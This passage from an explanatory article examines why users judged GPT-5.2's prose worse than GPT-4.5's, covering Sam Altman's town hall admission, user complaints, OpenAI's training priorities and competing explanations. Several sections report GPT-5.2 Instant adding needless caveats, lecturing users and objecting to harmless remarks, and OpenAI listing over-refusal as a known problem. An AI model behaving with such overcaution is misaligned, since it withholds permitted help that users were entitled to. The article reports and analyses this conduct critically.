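# Why GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5: the complaints, OpenAI's explanation and the evidence

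## What Altman said in January 2026, and the models he compared

GPT-5.2 is a family of large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025 to run its chatbot, ChatGPT. It beat earlier OpenAI models at coding, mathematics and office work, but many people who used it for writing thought it wrote worse than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. A developer raised this at a public event on 26 January 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, saying, "I think we just screwed that up."

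### The question and the answer

The event, listed on OpenAI's forum as *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, was a question-and-answer session for people who build software with OpenAI's models. ASCII.jp (2026) reported that Altman had announced it on X the day before as an experiment and said he wanted feedback as OpenAI began work on a new generation of tools. It was streamed live on YouTube at 4 p.m. Pacific time. It took place at the company's Mission Bay headquarters in San Francisco, according to *OpenAI Townhall*, an account by Nguyen, a student who attended and asked a question. Most of the hour was about subjects other than prose, including engineering jobs, the price of computing, biological risks and whether computers belong in kindergarten.

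Ben Hylak, chief technology officer of Raindrop, used writing as an example when asking whether OpenAI saw the future in specialised or general models. Hylak thought GPT-4.5 was the first model that was really good at writing. But people on X had lately been complaining about GPT-5 in ChatGPT, whose writing seemed "unwieldy" and "hard to read". Hylak granted that GPT-5 reasoned well and was a much better agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, but said its abilities had become uneven and were far stronger in programming than in writing.

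The fullest record of the exchange is Wallstreetcn's *We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection* (2026), a transcript translated into Chinese and back into English, which is why the title calls Altman "Ultraman". It is useful for following the order of the argument but not for exact wording. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* is more reliable for that because it quotes the original English.

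Altman began with the admission, then said OpenAI would make the GPT-5.x models that followed GPT-5.2 "hopefully much better at writing than 4.5 was". OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort on GPT-5.2 into making it "super good at intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering", and Altman still thought it had done so "for good reason". He explained that the company had "limited bandwidth" and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He said the future would belong mostly to "very good general purpose models", and that even a model meant for coding should "write well, too". Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), an English summary of the event, quotes him in support of this as calling intelligence "a surprisingly fungible thing", by which he meant that ability of one kind converts readily into ability of another, so a single model could do all of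 it well. He added that programming seemed especially important to push for the moment, and that OpenAI would try to catch up elsewhere quickly.

Hylak had asked about GPT-5, but Altman replied about GPT-5.2. Search Engine Journal and TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* both reported the question as one about GPT-5.2. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) referred more vaguely to "some versions of GPT-5". The difference may not matter, since GPT-5.2 was the newest version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT by then and Hylak may have used the family name for it. But GPT-5 had come out in August 2025, and GPT-5.1 had followed before GPT-5.2. If the complaints on X began with those earlier versions, a decision about where to put the effort on GPT-5.2 cannot fully explain them.

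The press also made some of Altman's remarks sound firmer than they were. TechRadar wrote in its headline that he "promises" better writing, but his own word was "hopefully". He ended more firmly, saying he thought future models would excel at all these things, though he gave no date. Wallstreetcn wrote in its summary that focusing on one thing sometimes "inevitably" leads to neglecting other areas, but "inevitably" is missing from Altman's answer in the transcript further down the same page. TechRadar concluded that OpenAI will always have to sacrifice some parts of ChatGPT to improve others. Altman's remark about fungible intelligence suggests the opposite. He described neglect, in which writing got little of the training effort and so failed to improve, not interference, in which training for one ability actively lowers another. More attention to writing should fix neglect but might not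 fix interference.

Altman was speaking off the cuff, to a questioner who had already supplied most of the diagnosis, and he offered no measurements. His answer is good evidence that he accepted the complaint, and fairly good evidence of what OpenAI had prioritized. It is much weaker evidence that those priorities caused the bad prose, because an executive can know what the staff spent their time on without knowing what would have happened if they had spent it differently.

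Altman also told the audience that by good writing he meant clear thought rather than beautiful prose, according to Stellar Moments. He gave the example of someone who asks a model to generate a complete application. That person will want the text inside it to be good, and will want the model to communicate clearly, with a thoughtful and sharp personality. This is close to what researchers call legibility, meaning how easily a human reader can follow and check a text. It leaves out much of what a novelist or speechwriter would want, such as rhythm, surprise or a voice, so a later model could meet Altman's standard and still disappoint people who had liked GPT-4.5 for its style. But "hard to read" is a complaint about clarity, so Altman was conceding a failure by his own standard.

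### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. The company said the model "feels more natural" to talk to, has greater "EQ", or emotional intelligence, and is "useful for tasks like improving writing". GPT-4.5 was also unusually large and expensive to run. It began its reply at once, unlike reasoning models, which first work through the problem in a long stretch of text that the user does not see. OpenAI already had reasoning models by then, o1 and o3, which were stronger at mathematics and code.

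The launch got a mixed reception. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025), a report in Fortune, ran under a headline saying that the model's capabilities already lagged those of competitors. In *On GPT-4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the model hard to place. He wrote that it had "better taste and aesthetics", verbal intelligence and a kind of abstract writing skill, but that anyone who needed reasoning or code should use something else. A reviewer for the website Indie Hackers, who had written a lot of fiction, called GPT-4.5 a "night-and-day better writer" than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and also preferred it to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same prompt. The review included a side-by-side comparison of texts by GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from a founder named there as "Ben Hyleck". He is probably Ben Hylak, who asked the question at the town hall. If so,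 the questioner had admired GPT-4.5's prose from the start.

These are a few people's impressions from the first days after launch, and they compare GPT-4.5 with the models of early 2025. Still, reviewers praised its prose when it was new, including some who found the rest of the model disappointing, so its reputation for writing did not come from nostalgia.

GPT-5.2 came nine and a half months later with a different purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) calls it the company's most capable series yet "for professional knowledge work" and lists spreadsheets, presentations, code, long documents and tasks with many steps. The post mentions writing only briefly, saying that one version of the model was better at technical writing and that early testers of that version noticed clearer explanations that put the key information first. It tells ChatGPT users to expect something "more structured,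 more reliable, and still enjoyable to talk to", nearly the reverse of what Hylak reported six weeks later. The post gives dozens of test scores but none for prose quality, and it never compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5. At the town hall, Altman used GPT-5.2 as a yardstick rather than treating it as a failure, and forecast that intelligence of its level would cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027.

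The name "GPT-5.2" covers three products. GPT-5.2 Instant gives quick answers, and OpenAI described it as a "workhorse" for everyday questions, how-to guides, technical writing and translation. GPT-5.2 Thinking produces long, hidden reasoning before it replies, and OpenAI meant it for coding, long documents, mathematics and planning. GPT-5.2 Pro is the slowest and most capable of the three, and is meant for hard questions "where a higher-quality answer is worth the wait".

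People chatting with Instant and researchers testing Thinking are reading the output of different models, so a claim about "GPT-5.2's writing" may apply to only one of them. The names are easy to confuse because in OpenAI's programming interface for developers, "gpt-5.2" means Thinking and "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" means Instant. Developers can set how much reasoning Thinking does, from none to a new maximum called "xhigh". OpenAI took most of its published scores from Thinking at or near the top of that range. For Instant, the version it recommended for everyday work, it published little beyond three safety scores on conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional dependence. Altman did not say which version's writing had gotten worse.

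### How a model learns to write

The arguments about what happened to GPT-5.2 turn on the stages by which companies train such models.

The first and largest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, one word or piece of a word at a time. Given the opening of an obituary, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the journalist chose more likely. Over an enormous number of these adjustments, the model learns grammar, facts, and how obituaries, sermons and instruction manuals sound.

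Engineers judge the result on text the model has never seen, because it could do well on familiar text from memory. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff who worked on that model and found the company's private code especially good for this purpose, because they knew no copy was in circulation. This test measures how well a model predicts computer code, so a better score doesn't show whether its essays have become more pleasant to read.

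Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not yet learned to answer as an assistant. Given the question "How do I descale a kettle?", a base model may continue with two more questions about kettles, because many web pages list questions one after another. It can imitate many styles, good and bad, and has no settled style of its own.

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into a product. In its simplest form, it trains the model to imitate sample answers that people have written, after which the model answers the question about the kettle with a short list of steps. Post-training also strongly influences how the model writes, including how long its answers are, how often they use bullet points, and whether they open with a compliment.

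Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and the training program makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model tries to solve an equation eight times, and only the two attempts that write out every intermediate step are correct. After training on many such cases, the model will write out its steps more often. Developers use this method to teach reasoning models to work through a problem before answering.

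A checkable reward, often called a verifiable reward in the technical literature, is a score that a program can compute. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list of names, the program runs the function on some test lists and awards one point if every list comes out in order and zero otherwise. The score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it is the same whether the accompanying explanation is clear or unreadable.

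No program can check a condolence letter in that way, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate which letters people will prefer. People read pairs of letters and pick the better of each pair, and the reward model learns to give the preferred letters higher scores. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer letter A to letter B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a lead of one point means that about 73 per cent of readers should prefer A. The reward model can then score millions of new letters without anyone reading them. But its scores are only estimates, and they reflect the habits of the people who chose between the letters, so if those people tended to pick the longer letter, reinforcement learning will produce long letters.

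The prose could have got worse at any of these points. GPT-5.2's base model may have been worse at writing than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI may have spent too little of its post-training on writing, which is Altman's account. Or heavy training on checkable rewards may have pushed the prose towards a style that a program scores highly but readers find tiring. In its launch post, OpenAI did not describe GPT-5.2's base model or disclose how it had divided post-training between answers that a program can check and writing that only a reader can judge, so the post does not establish which explanation is right.

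## What users disliked in GPT-5.2's writing

People who disliked GPT-5.2's writing had different complaints. Some found its answers hard to follow because they were dense or convoluted, or because their authoritative tone seemed forced. Others understood the answers but found them flat. Many objected to a preachy or overbearing tone, and many to caveats that delayed the answer. A text can have any of these faults without the others. A story can be clear but lifeless, for example. The faults may also have different causes. Training a model to be cautious will probably produce more caveats, however much effort the company puts into coding.

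In December 2025, Mowshowitz gathered early reactions to GPT-5.2 in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. In March 2026, users of OpenAI's developer forum filled a long thread, *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, after learning that the company would withdraw GPT-5.1 on 11 March. On 3 March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* printed replies by GPT-5.2 Instant beside those of its successor to show what the company had improved.

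### Text that is hard to follow

Hylak made this kind of complaint at the town hall but gave no examples. Two people in Mowshowitz's collection were more specific. Nostream, who had asked GPT-5.2 general and technical questions in the ChatGPT app, noticed "more math and complexity" than in GPT-5.1, and answers "trying to sound smart and authoritative". Aladdin Kumar said the model would stop mid-sentence to announce a mistake, check it and carry on, which made the logic "very difficult to follow". Asking it to "explain this answer" got him "the most convoluted thing", but asking it to walk through the thought process got a reply he found wonderful. So the model could explain itself clearly, at least for Kumar, but often only when the user happened on the right phrase. Neither user said whether they were using Instant or Thinking.

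Some users complained that GPT-5.2 overused lists. After two weeks of testing, almost all of it with Thinking and Pro, Shumer (2025) complained in *My GPT-5.2 Review* of bulleted lists "when a few clear paragraphs would serve better". Allie Miller, an AI entrepreneur quoted in VentureBeat's *GPT-5.2 first impressions*, asked a simple question and got "58 bullets and numbered points". But Nostream, one of Mowshowitz's respondents, found GPT-5.2 more concise than GPT-5.1, and another thought it was so much less wordy that its deeper analyses suffered. The two complaints are compatible, because bullet points and clipped sentences both tend to drop the words that connect one point to the next, so the reader has to work out the connection.

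One of OpenAI's published samples is a good example of the writing users disliked. A user asked what the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball off-season was and why it mattered. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets and listed what the deal represented, including "escalating top-end payroll stratification" and "future labor leverage implications", meaning that the richest teams are outspending the rest by more and more and that players will bargain from a stronger position. The reply ended with "It's not just a signing — it's a signal", which sounds like a conclusion but adds very little. It also sounded authoritative while being out of date, since Soto had signed the previous winter. OpenAI criticised the reply for being out of date but did not object to the wording.

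Shumer's overall verdict was favourable. Apart from the bullet points, he thought the writing "somewhat better" than GPT-5.1's. For some writing-heavy work he preferred GPT-5.2 Pro to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which he otherwise rated slightly higher. He found Pro's prose rougher, but its message was often clearer and better organised. This is the most direct evidence against the complaint about clarity, but it concerns Pro, which would handle few everyday questions.

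### Flat prose

Users made this complaint about both Instant and Thinking. In the forum thread, a programmer who writes fiction as a hobby called GPT-5.2 Thinking reliable for building small tools but "out of tune with the context" in fiction and design. The programmer found it worse than GPT-5.1 Thinking at both, even after using all 1,500 characters that ChatGPT allows for personal style instructions. Another user had used GPT-5.1 to write stories in which characters from different fictional worlds met. This user said that GPT-5.2 made all the characters serious and brooding and that the scenes read like an essay on why a park has trees in it, adding, "It feels like I generated homework or something." A third person had kept a subscription mainly because GPT-5.1 Thinking was good at editing and drafting, but found that with GPT-5.2 "all the texts turn out dry and dull".

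One of Mowshowitz's respondents singled out Instant as "just colorless". In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins reports that Mehul Gupta, a data scientist, also thought Instant had declined and complained of a "flatter tone" and worse translation.

Some people liked its creative work. Cheng Zuo, commenting on Messina's *GPT-5.2* page on Product Hunt, called the model "quite good" at creative writing compared with GPT-5.1. The economist Tyler Cowen said it could write a poem in Spanish as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda. Daniel Waldman doubted this and, after trying it, found the result impressive but below Neruda's median. Shumer's experience was more mixed. He asked the model to come up with fifty plot ideas before choosing one for a story, and it produced all fifty, where most models stop at about ten. When he then asked for a 200-page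 book, it attempted the whole thing, but the pages were "weak and short". GPT-5.2 seems to have been unusually diligent about creative assignments, though not necessarily good at them.

The poem among OpenAI's samples shows what people may have meant by flat. The user wanted a short, moving poem about a Philadelphia mailman on his last round before retirement. GPT-5.2 Instant introduced its poem as having "a quiet emotional punch", so the reader knows what to feel before the first line. The rowhouses and stoops belong to Philadelphia, but the man has no particular street or customers. Neighbours wave "as if rehearsing a goodbye", and at the last door his hands tremble from "the tenderness of leaving a life built one small delivery at a time". The poem is flat because it names the feeling instead of describing something that would produce it, and with small changes it could be about a retiring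 milkman. OpenAI was milder, calling the poem "still good" but a little too reliant on "sentiment and abstraction".

Some users who called GPT-5.2 flat were talking about its manner rather than its prose. The forum thread opens with a user who had sent both models a photograph of a pet fish. GPT-5.1, as the user remembered it, replied with something like "Wow! Is this your fish?", and GPT-5.2 with "I see a fish. What would you like me to do?" The second reply is fine as writing, but the user missed the warmth. Miles Brundage, another of Mowshowitz's respondents, ranked GPT-5.2 alongside Claude Opus 4.5 as the least sycophantic of the models he compared, and Mowshowitz suspected that this was part of why people disliked its personality. Some of those asking for warmth may therefore have been missing flattery. That does not explain the complaints about dull stories, since a story can be vivid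 without flattering the reader.

### Preachy tone and needless caveats

Preachiness and caveats often occur together, and forum users tended to list them that way, but they are different. A preachy model consoles or corrects the reader as if they were fragile or badly intentioned, while a caveat qualifies the answer by stating what the model will not do or what might go wrong. The model can lecture without delaying the answer, or add a long disclaimer that is perfectly polite.

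The forum complaints about tone were angry. One user called GPT-5.2 "infantilizing and condescending", and another objected to being handled like a "high-risk patient" at any sign of emotion. The most careful account came from a user with a master's degree in rhetoric. This user had remarked in passing, in cruder words, that a public figure was a bad human being, and GPT-5.2 replied that it could not support this because the man had no criminal conviction. When the user regenerated the reply, the model sometimes objected to a different harmless sentence in the same message. The user did not mind disagreement, but these objections were beside the point and stopped the conversation from getting anywhere.

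This user later compared the two versions. Instant became rigid at even mild rudeness about a living public figure, and sometimes argued against things the user had never said. Thinking objected once, then carried on normally if the user gave a reasonable answer. Most people who complained of preachiness did not say which version they meant. These trials suggest that the problem was worse in Instant, though one person's trials cannot settle the question.

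In OpenAI's dating sample, also from Instant, a user asked in one lower-case sentence, without further detail, why they could not find love in San Francisco. The reply began: "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user had not mentioned feeling broken. OpenAI criticized only this opening, which it called unnecessary and unhelpful, but the rest of the reply has the same tone. With only that sentence to go on, it suggests that the user may be "attracting the same emotionally unavailable archetype", adds that none of this makes them "unlovable", and offers to "diagnose this properly". The reply is also somewhat authoritative, stating in a heading that the city's gender imbalance "Is Real" but giving no figure in the text beneath.

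The archery sample has too many caveats. A user wanted help with trajectory calculations for a very long shot. GPT-5.2 Instant said yes, then said it could not help with "accurately hitting a real target at long range", then listed five kinds of "safe + useful" help. It then started on the physics with the textbook formula for how far a projectile travels without air resistance, R = v² sin(2θ)/g, where v is the launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. After more conditions, it ended with its one useful question, which was whether this was for a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery. The caveats delayed the answer and gave little protection, since the formula works equally well for a fictional bow and a real one, and the reply went on to explain how to allow for drag.

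OpenAI admitted to both faults in Instant. It said it had heard that the model could be "overly cautious or preachy", and agreed that its tone could feel "cringe", with phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." According to TechRadar's *‘We heard your feedback loud and clear’*, users complained that simple questions got a long list of the chatbot's limitations in return. In *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's annoying calm down tone*, Samaa TV infers that the cautious manner may be connected with lawsuits alleging that conversations with chatbots had damaged people's mental health, some of them involving suicide. If so, the preachiness and the caveats came from a deliberate choice by OpenAI, and Altman's account of neglected writing does not explain them.

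### How far the complaints can be trusted

Mowshowitz asked his readers for reactions and says he printed every productive reply, favourable or not, along with anything elsewhere that stood out or seemed representative. The collection is good evidence of the kinds of things people noticed. Strangers using the model for different purposes independently called it "robotic", "corporate" and "boring", so they were probably responding to something real. But the collection can't show how common the experience was, because his readers follow AI closely, those with strong feelings are more likely to answer, and they were answering within days of the launch. Mowshowitz himself found the response "remarkably muted" and attributed that to fatigue with new models.

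Several people who liked GPT-5.2 praised the qualities that others disliked. One enjoyed the "deep critical analysis". Another found the model "very corporate and no nonsense" but recommended it to anyone wanting "the best answer with minimal fluff". Mowshowitz similarly considered it a solid choice for "just the facts" but not fun to talk to. After testing the model on 8,100 lines of deliberately confusing input, Zieminski argued in *ChatGPT 5.2* that "it feels worse" is the wrong way to evaluate it. That position is reasonable for document analysis but harder to defend for short stories, because people read them mostly for how they feel to read.

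The Reddit comments are weaker evidence. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* (2025) gathered them less than a day after launch, and they are mostly single lines such as "Boring. No spark." TechRadar warned that the unhappy users might be a vocal minority among 800 million weekly users. The forum thread came later, and its posters had used the model for longer, but they had come to save GPT-5.1, so they did not start out neutral.

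One forum user gave the same prompts to GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, then asked each model which of the two answers was stronger, without saying which model had written which. Both models picked GPT-5.1's answer in roughly 90 per cent of the comparisons. But the user always put GPT-5.1's answer first, so a bias towards the first answer would have given the same result, and no human judged any of the answers.

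Opinions of GPT-5.2 also depended on which models people compared it with. After GPT-5.1 had gone and newer models had arrived, one forum user wrote that GPT-5.2 was "originally detestable" but had become relatively suitable for creative people. GPT-5.2 had presumably not improved much in the meantime, but the alternatives had changed. The forum is poor evidence about GPT-4.5 because its users compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 and, further back, GPT-4o, which many of them had been attached to. At the town hall, Hylak did compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5, but other people had been comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 since the previous summer.

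### Complaints about GPT-5 in 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. This led to the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Much of the backlash was about the removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who had lost a working routine and others who felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

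Some users were angry about GPT-5's writing, and their complaints sound much like those made about GPT-5.2 four months later. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5’s downgrades* quotes Reddit users who complained of short, insufficient replies and "more obnoxious AI stylized talking". One user called the model "creatively and emotionally flat" and said GPT-4o had brought out a livelier version of their own literary voice.

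Reviewers disagreed about whether GPT-5 wrote better than earlier models. Platformer's Casey Newton thought it "clearly superior" to OpenAI's past models at creative writing, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, listed fewer hallucinations and better writing as its two big gains. But *GPT-5 review* (2025), by a tester who thought GPT-5 "truly exceptional at software engineering", found it "actually worse at writing than GPT-4.5", and perhaps worse than GPT-4o. Ashley Childress, a programmer, called GPT-4.5 "the creative genius and absolutely perfect for writing" when discussing her post about GPT-5, *Three AIs and a Funeral* (2025).

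These judgements are partly compatible. Mowshowitz was comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3, and thought the quick version of GPT-5 was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. A model could easily write better than o3 and worse than GPT-4.5. He also noted in a companion post that it was often unclear which version of GPT-5 people were reacting to. The same problem arose with GPT-5.2.

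That autumn Altman said that new models should get better for most users, and not only at science and coding. GPT-5.1 looked to some people like a step in that direction. A forum user who paid for two ChatGPT subscriptions said it had fixed the "constipated" tone of early GPT-5. But GPT-5.2's style reminded Nostream of GPT-5 and OpenAI's coding models. The user with two subscriptions thought an update on 10 February 2026, meant to make the tone "more measured and grounded", had made it even flatter.

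If these users are right, the writing got worse with GPT-5, recovered somewhat with GPT-5.1 and got worse again with GPT-5.2, which followed only weeks later. Altman's explanation could apply only to the last change. A company can change a model's manner through post-training much faster than it can pretrain a new model, but the quick decline after GPT-5.1 would point to post-training only if GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 shared a base model. Mowshowitz took the reports of new weaknesses in GPT-5.2 as a sign that the two were not closely related.

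## OpenAI's explanation: limited effort went to reasoning and coding

Interviews with other OpenAI executives in December 2025 make Altman's town hall statement that the company prioritized reasoning and coding credible. It is harder to show that those priorities made the prose worse, because a model's writing doesn't necessarily decline when it gets less attention.

### What "bandwidth" can mean in a laboratory

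Altman blamed "limited bandwidth" but did not say what was in short supply. Computing power is the obvious candidate. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described how the company rations it in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. The research staff of about 500 can tell where a project ranks from how much computing power it gets. Chen said the hardest decisions were about projects "we just can't fund right now", and that anything outside the main priorities had to be "clearly number two".

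Chen did not say where writing ranked. But a laboratory that works this way can easily go several months without improving its models' prose, even if no one has decided that prose doesn't matter. The shortage of computing power also results partly from OpenAI's own choices. Chen said that exploratory research uses more of it than training the models the company releases.

Researchers' time is scarce too. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Training data is also a constraint, because a laboratory needs new human judgements of essays when the model's style changes, whereas it can reuse a bank of programming exercises for every new model.

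Coding is also easier to evaluate than writing, for a similar reason. Chen recalled that OpenAI tracked its reasoning models' results in programming contests during development, and that he learned in a meeting one day that they had passed his own level. The quality of a paragraph is harder to measure, so researchers may not notice if it declines.

GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1, so if someone noticed a fault in its prose late, the fault would have had to be serious enough to justify delaying the release to fix it.

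OpenAI could fix a shortage of computing power for writing by giving writing a higher priority. But extra computing power would help much less if OpenAI lacked a reliable way to tell good prose from bad, and might even train the model more thoroughly on the wrong preferences.

### Why coding came first

OpenAI had an early lead in AI for programming, but Anthropic's Claude had since become especially popular with businesses. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that by some figures Claude had overtaken OpenAI's market share. Two days before GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference that the company was working to get more businesses to adopt its tools. He said OpenAI lacked products that an employee could direct but that also worked deep inside a company's own systems, such as a coding assistant with access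 to all of its code (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). He also wanted to invest in longer and more complex tasks. Products like these need a model that can write code, use other software and work for hours without losing track of the task.

Google threatened ChatGPT more directly. In November it had released Gemini 3, which had strong results in mathematics and code, and its Gemini app already had 650 million monthly users. ChatGPT still had far more users, but OpenAI was spending heavily and, Goldman reported, counting on raising another $100 billion.

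OpenAI had good reason to want its next model to catch up in coding, even if people who used ChatGPT for essays and stories had to wait for improvements. A business can see whether a program runs and estimate roughly how many hours it saved, and will probably forgive a clumsy explanation that comes with it. A customer who switches to Claude for coding may also move the rest of the company's work there.

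### The code red of December 2025

On 1 December, ten days before the launch, Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red", which meant putting other work aside to improve ChatGPT. He delayed several plans, including those for advertising and AI agents. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, told reporters that a code red was "a way to really define priorities and define things that can be deprioritized". Chen later said OpenAI had declared several before, each time telling employees to drop lower-priority tasks and focus on one goal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

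The code red came too late to explain GPT-5.2's prose. Simo said that OpenAI had been building the model "for many months". Outside companies had been testing it for several weeks before the launch, and Kahn inferred that OpenAI had finished it before the code red. Altman wrote in his memo that a new reasoning model, due the following week, already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. In an interview recorded a few days after Gemini 3 came out, Chen also referred to unreleased OpenAI models that performed at its level.

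OpenAI may have made some changes to GPT-5.2 between giving it to testers and releasing it. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* relayed reports that the company had brought the launch forward. Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week. An earlier launch could have reduced the time for final polishing, but it could not have changed where most of the effort had gone over the preceding months.

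Altman wanted the code red to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, according to AP, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Those aims had little to do with coding and, if anything, should have helped people who used ChatGPT for conversation and everyday writing. The code red shows how readily OpenAI moved staff and computing power from one goal to another, which makes Altman's account more plausible. But the decision he described at the town hall must have come earlier.

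### What the choice bought

OpenAI reported large gains in the areas it had favoured. On GDPval, a test in which experts compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9 per cent of the comparisons, against 38.8 per cent for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model must fix realistic problems in existing software, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 55.6 per cent, up from 50.8 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles designed to resist memorization, the score tripled from 17.6 to 52.9 per cent.

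Some of these gains look smaller on closer inspection. The GDPval figures count ties as successes, and GPT-5.2 tied far more often than GPT-5. On clear wins alone, GPT-5.2 scored 49.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 35.5 per cent, which cuts the lead from 32 points to 14. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noted that GPT-5.2 Thinking had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacked. On the coding and puzzle tests, OpenAI ran each model at its maximum reasoning effort, which was higher for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, so some of the improvement may have come from longer thinking.

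Independent tests showed a more modest advance. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reported that GPT-5.2 scored 73 on an index of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points above GPT-5.1 and level with Gemini 3 Pro. On the company's coding index, GPT-5.2 also tied with Gemini 3 Pro and scored two points higher than Claude Opus 4.5.

None of these scores measures prose. GDPval comes closest because its human judges look at whole pieces of work, but those include spreadsheets, diagrams and schedules, and OpenAI published no separate score for the wording. In its launch post, OpenAI listed the model's tendency to refuse too many requests as a known problem, but it did not list any problems with style.

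OpenAI had also done targeted work on how GPT-5.2 responds to people in distress, which Altman didn't include in his list of priorities. Instant's score on OpenAI's mental health test rose from 0.883 to 0.995. Kahn quoted Simo calling safety "a top priority". The work on distress, rather than neglect of writing, may explain some of the preachiness and caveats.

### Why neglect alone does not explain a decline

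A language model's abilities stay the same until someone trains it further or replaces it, so it does not get worse at writing merely because its developers are working on something else. Neglect of writing therefore explains why GPT-5.2 might write no better than an older model, but not why it would write worse.

Suppose a panel of readers scores the old model's writing 70 out of 100 and, some months later, the new model's writing 62. At least three different sequences of events could have produced these scores.

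The first possibility is interference. In this scenario, the new model scores 70 for writing early in its training, but heavy training on code and mathematics then lowers the score, perhaps by rewarding a terse style that suits calculations. Copies of the model saved during training would score 70, 67, 65 and finally 62. If OpenAI gave the next model even more of the same training and changed nothing else, its writing score would probably fall further, say to 57. Extra training on writing could raise the score again, but it would conflict with the coding training, and the model might lose some of its skill at code.

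The new model may instead have started lower. In that case, it has a different base model from the old one and scores 62 for writing from the beginning, and nobody works to raise that score. Copies saved during training would all score about 62, however much coding training came between them. The next model would stay near 62 if it had the same base and OpenAI again ignored writing. If OpenAI did work on writing, the score should rise without any loss in coding.

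It is also possible that the writing stayed the same but readers grew tired of its tidy lists and neat closing lines. In that case, they would give the old model 62 today as well, and the next model would score even lower if it kept the same style. Training on readers' preferences from a year earlier would not help, but training on new judgements from current readers would.

Altman's explanation is most plausible if GPT-5.2 started from a lower level of writing quality. Post-training has to begin again with each new base model, so careful work on an older model's prose doesn't automatically carry over. OpenAI could therefore have made the writing worse simply by not repeating that work. There is some evidence that the starting point changed. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had improved GPT-5.2 "across the board", including in pretraining,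 though he would not describe the methods. Chen said that OpenAI had concentrated on pretraining for the previous six months. Neither said that GPT-5.2 had a new base model, and how its base compares with GPT-4.5's is a separate question.

Coding training may have interfered with the model's writing, and Altman's remarks do not rule this out. He said only where most of the effort went, and a smaller share for writing does not necessarily mean less work on it. If a company doubles its total effort and cuts writing's share from 20 per cent to 10, writing gets as much work as before. If the writing still got worse, there would have to be another cause, and the extra coding training would be an obvious candidate. OpenAI could test this by scoring the prose of copies of the model saved during training, but it has not published any such scores.

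A change in taste is the least likely explanation for complaints that GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-5.1, since some users tried both models within a few weeks or on the same prompts. It is more plausible for the comparison with GPT-4.5, because the eleven months between that model's launch and the town hall were long enough for people to tire of a style or to remember an older model as better than it was. The most direct check would be to show current readers texts by GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 without telling them which model wrote each.

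The histories can also be combined. A model might start at 66, lose four points to interference and then seem worse than it is to readers who are tired of its mannerisms. Which of them had the largest effect still matters, because Altman's hope of much better writing is far less certain if every advance in coding makes the prose worse. Neglect is also easier for a chief executive to admit, because it implies that the company can fix the problem whenever it chooses.

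### Whether intelligence is "fungible"

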